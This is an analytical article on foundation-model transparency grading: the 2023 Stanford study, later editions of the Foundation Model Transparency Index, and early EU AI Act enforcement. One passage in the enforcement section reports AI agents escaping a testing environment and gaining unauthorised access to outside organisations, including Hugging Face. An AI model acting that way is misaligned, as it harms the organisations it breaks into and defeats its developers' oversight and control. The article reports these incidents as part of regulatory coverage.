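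Aleph Alpha came last in 2023 and earned nothing on the three data requirements, yet its Kolibri-1 now has one of only two A+ grades for transparency. Anthropic also earned nothing for data in 2023, so even a mediocre summary improves on what it published then. But the two sets of grades measure different things, and a company's 2023 score is a poor guide to how well it fills in a form three years later.

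The best summaries mostly come from small developers and public-interest projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. DeepSeek-V4, from a Chinese company known for open models, got a D+ on both measures, so releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good summary. Of the 64 summaries graded, 44 got a C or lower for usefulness, which on the lab's scale means the documentation isn't useful.

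In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. In the 2023 grading, naming websites could have earned a provider the fourth point for data sources. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version, so a publisher couldn't check whether its pages were included. Some companies were vague even about what they had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

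These grades share one weakness with the Stanford scores. The lab assumes that a summary is correct unless it contradicts itself, so a provider can earn an A+ by filling in the form well even if its answers are false. The lab also chose the weights using its own judgement. But the finding about websites doesn't depend on the weights or on whether the answers are true, and it is the more serious problem for a copyright holder.

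### Developers on Hugging Face

The lab's list covers well-known models, but Hugging Face hosts millions of smaller projects. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications there, and found that only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the AI Act. About four fifths of those mentions were statements about compliance or responsibility. These were often a single sentence and tended to focus on who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied.

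This is a poor measure of compliance. A developer can meet a duty without naming the law, and most of these pages probably don't describe a model that needs a training summary. The study is more useful for showing how unsure some developers are about the rules. One wrote that a model fell outside the Act because its training took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations, but that figure comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, not from the law.

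The Act may also be one reason that a model graded in 2023 was withdrawn. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a discussion in which the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that they had deprecated both versions, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act and partly to tidy up their range of models.

### The AI Office begins enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a training summary or hadn't answered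 its informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. In early December the AI Office was still investigating the training summaries.

Security has attracted more attention. The Stanford team did not grade it in 2023, but it was among the first things the AI Office asked the developers of the most advanced models about. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into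 Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

The Act may not cover these cases. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply to testing at that stage. If they are right, the EU could have little power over a model before release, when its developer may know least about what it can do, even if it regulates the model strictly afterwards.

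In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about computing power and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties still depend on the providers' own declarations.

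## How did the grading lead to the Foundation Model Transparency Index?

In June 2023 the Stanford team called its grading the start of a broader initiative to assess and improve providers' transparency. The next step, four months later, was *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed. The Index had eight authors, including all four who wrote the June study.

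Eight of the ten providers graded in June reappeared in the October index, while Amazon and Inflection replaced Aleph Alpha and EleutherAI. The researchers wanted established companies that they could track for years, which probably explains why they left out EleutherAI, a research group. Five of the flagship models were also the same: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Command, Jurassic-2 and Stable Diffusion 2.

The Index paper cites the June study as an example of a more complex scoring scheme. It also uses Parliament's draft to show how legislators might use the Index. They might notice that the draft didn't adequately cover the people who prepare training data or a model's effects on society, and that its duty to summarize copyrighted data was too vague.

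### From legal duties to 100 indicators

The Index has 32 "upstream" indicators on the data, labor and computing power used to build a model, 33 on the model itself, and 35 "downstream" indicators on its distribution and use. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies.

| | June 2023 grading | October 2023 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Duties in Parliament's draft | A general concept of transparency |
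| Scoring | 12 requirements, 0 to 4 points each | 100 indicators, 0 or 1 point each |
| Agreement between scorers | Kappa 0.74 | Kappa 0.67 (85.2% of scores identical) |
| Companies' chance to respond | Invitation after publication | Two weeks to contest scores before publication |
| Average score | 20 of 48 (42%) | 37 of 100 |
| Highest score | 36 of 48 (75%) | 54 of 100 |

Moving away from the draft law let the researchers ask about matters such as data workers' wages and whether users can seek redress for harm. It also let them repeat the exercise however legislators rewrote the Act. But the June requirements came from an elected parliament, while the researchers chose the indicators themselves, drawing on academic literature and public debate. A company that missed a point in October hadn't published something the researchers considered important, which is a weaker charge than failing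 to meet a proposed legal duty.

Yes-or-no questions leave less to a scorer's judgment, but they give a company that discloses almost enough the same score as one that discloses nothing. Stable Diffusion 2, for example, received all four points for compute in June, including one for the model's size and one for the number of training operations. In October it received neither of the corresponding points, because the new indicators required the size of every component and a more precise figure for training compute, which none of the ten companies gave.

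Kappa fell even though the questions became simpler, but the scorers didn't necessarily disagree more often. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is higher with two possible scores than with five. The reported figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the Index's scores. The scorers actually agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores and settled the other 148 or so by discussion.

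Letting companies respond before publication was a clear improvement. All ten replied, and eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each. These eight gained an average of 1.25 points, or 10 in total, so lobbying can't have changed the results much. But the correspondence stayed private, and the paper gives only averages. In its critique of the Index, EleutherAI suggested publishing the changes along with the arguments for them.

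The October paper also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of both studies, had worked on data governance for BLOOM, the top-scoring model in June, and was one of more than 350 authors on its paper. The connection is modest given the number of authors, and a second person independently scored every model, but it is also relevant to the June grades.

### Why the scores moved

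The eight companies in both studies scored as follows, with the June totals converted to percentages:

| Company | June flagship | June score | October flagship | October score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | BLOOM | 75% | BLOOMZ | 53% |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 56% | PaLM 2 | 40% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 52% | GPT-4 | 48% |
| Cohere | Command | 48% | Command | 34% |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 46% | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47% |
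| Meta | LLaMA | 44% | Llama 2 | 54% |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 17% | Jurassic-2 | 25% |
| Anthropic | Claude | 15% | Claude 2 | 36% |

Among the five unchanged models, PaLM 2's score fell by 16 percentage points and Jurassic-2's rose by 8. Their makers may have updated some documents in between, but most of the change probably comes from the new scale.

Anthropic's 21-point rise is larger than any of these, and new documentation explains part of it. Bommasani and colleagues note that the company published much more about Claude 2 than about the first Claude, including a model card (a standard summary of a model's properties). Anthropic earned points for reporting how well Claude 2's risk mitigations worked and for letting third parties assess the model's risks.

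The index's scale also helped raise scores. All ten companies satisfied seven of the indicators, such as having terms of service and stating whether a model produces text or images. The June team had left out requirements it considered trivial, so companies got no credit for meeting them. On data and compute, Claude had scored 0 out of 20 in June, and Claude 2 still satisfied none of the 17 indicators.

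Hugging Face's standing fell partly because its flagship changed from BLOOM to BLOOMZ, a later model built from BLOOM. BLOOM's makers had documented its computing and energy use well enough to earn full marks in June, but BLOOMZ earned only one of seven points for compute. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that documentation can get lost when developers adapt a model and don't update the original records.

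### Which June findings held

Copyright remained the most obvious gap. No company earned the points for disclosing the copyright status or licenses of its training data. In June BigScience had earned 3 out of 4 for BLOOM's data, but the makers of BLOOMZ hadn't documented the additional data they used. According to the detailed scores, only Hugging Face earned the point for steps to limit copyrighted material, but according to the paper's text, no company did.

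Companies still found it easier to describe risks than to show they had reduced them. They averaged 62% on indicators about capabilities but only 26% on mitigations. None gave outsiders enough information to reproduce its tests of mitigations.

Open developers also kept their lead on data and computing resources. Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI averaged 53% on upstream indicators, while the seven closed developers averaged 9%.

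But closed developers no longer led in deployment. Open developers averaged 49% on downstream indicators, and closed developers averaged 43%. In June the deployment score had covered only three requirements, and several of the new indicators suited open developers. For example, all three open developers published version numbers, change logs and policies for retiring models, earning 9 out of 9 points, while the closed developers earned 10 out of 21.

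A change in criteria could favor a different group of providers on the same topic. In June, closed providers did well on labeling machine-generated content within their own services. Under the October indicator, developers could earn a point by disclosing a way to detect their model's output, and only Stability AI did.

The choice of companies mattered too. Among the eight companies in both studies, closed providers earned 57% of the deployment points in June and open providers 36%. On the October downstream indicators, closed providers earned 49% and open providers 50%. So the new questions, and probably better documentation for Llama 2, removed the closed providers' lead. The low scores of Amazon and Inflection, two closed providers added in October, then put the open providers ahead.

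Bommasani and colleagues conclude that closed developers' greater control over deployment doesn't make them more forthcoming about it. This is a fair criticism of closed companies, which can often count their users but published almost nothing about them. But it isn't good evidence that open developers are more transparent about deployment, because no developer in either group disclosed how many people its model affected, or in which industries or countries.

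The team's advice on open models changed more than its evidence did. In June, the team wanted the EU to consider stronger deployment duties for anyone bringing a model to market. In October, the larger team warned policymakers against rules that would make open models considerably harder to build, such as a duty to monitor all downstream use. The two positions can be reconciled, since a law could require better documentation without requiring monitoring. But as a general argument that protecting open models promotes transparency, the October warning relied on evidence from three well-resourced developers, and the researchers cautioned against assuming that all open developers were similar.

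### The later editions

The Index has had two further editions. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports from seven companies; researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

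For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen of the 19 companies they contacted did so. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which could account for most of the 21-point rise in the average score.

Part of the increase therefore came from the change in method. The researchers asked companies for facts they might never have found on their own, and companies that expected a poor score could decline to take part. But the final reports included the new information, so the public learned more. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, the same model as before, whereas OpenAI gained only one for GPT-4. A company that wanted to disclose more could evidently do so within months, without building a new model.

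Stanford HAI announced the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index on 9 December 2025 in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

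The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. The researchers made several indicators more demanding and added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. The other nine averaged about 49. Mistral had the largest drop, 37 points, and no longer submitted its own report that year.

Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new flagship model. Meta, which had come first in 2023, lost 29 points between the second and third editions.

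The 2025 results also make it harder to treat open developers as one group, because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The five open developers averaged about 50 and the eight closed ones about 35. Most of that lead comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the open average falls to about 39.

A company's customers may affect its transparency more than whether it releases its weights. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer's flagship model is closed. These companies may write documentation because business customers can ask for it before signing a contract. The results also weaken the 2023 argument that encouraging open models will promote transparency, because three of the most influential open developers disclosed relatively little.

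### Gaming and the limits of disclosure

On 26 October 2023, four researchers published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a long critique of the first Index, on EleutherAI's blog. One of them, Lambert (2023), objected that the Index compared open and closed models directly, although outsiders can't verify most of what closed developers say.

EleutherAI argued that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. It calculated that releasing weights and training data was worth only 3 points out of 100. The Index team replied that releasing weights could help a developer satisfy six indicators, but OpenAI had earned five of those six points for GPT-4 without releasing any weights. EleutherAI added that more than ten questions didn't apply to a research model such as BLOOMZ, whose makers had no customers to ban and no usage data to report.

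EleutherAI also found what it considered factual errors and said BLOOMZ should have scored 85, not 53. For example, BLOOMZ lost a point for not naming the owner of its hardware, though the information was in a paper linked from its documentation. The critics acknowledged that they were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. Some of the disputed points also depend on whether a question should apply. But under the Index's rules a company could earn a point by linking to the relevant information, so the hardware objection looks sound.

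The critics worried more that a published score would become a target. Companies could hire staff to write a document for every indicator, and the critics expected this "pay-to-win game" to favor large companies. The 2025 results don't fit that prediction well, since two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, outscored Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they put in more effort, by writing their own reports and engaging more with the researchers.

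The 2023 Index paper had already acknowledged the risk of gaming. A company could exploit the generous scoring by publishing minor details, or earn some points by stating that it didn't share certain information. The paper recommended using the Index alongside other measures of how companies behave. The stricter scoring in 2025 should make empty disclosures less rewarding, but it can't stop companies from choosing what to disclose based on what will raise their scores.

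The Index also rewards disclosure whether or not the disclosed conduct is good. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a developer that reveals it pays data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while one that pays $20 but keeps this private earns nothing. They argued that such information is a first step towards judging companies' conduct. That is a good reason to collect it, since a journalist or regulator could act on the one-cent wage. But a reader who sees only the total score wouldn't know about the wage, and might think the higher-scoring company is the more responsible one.
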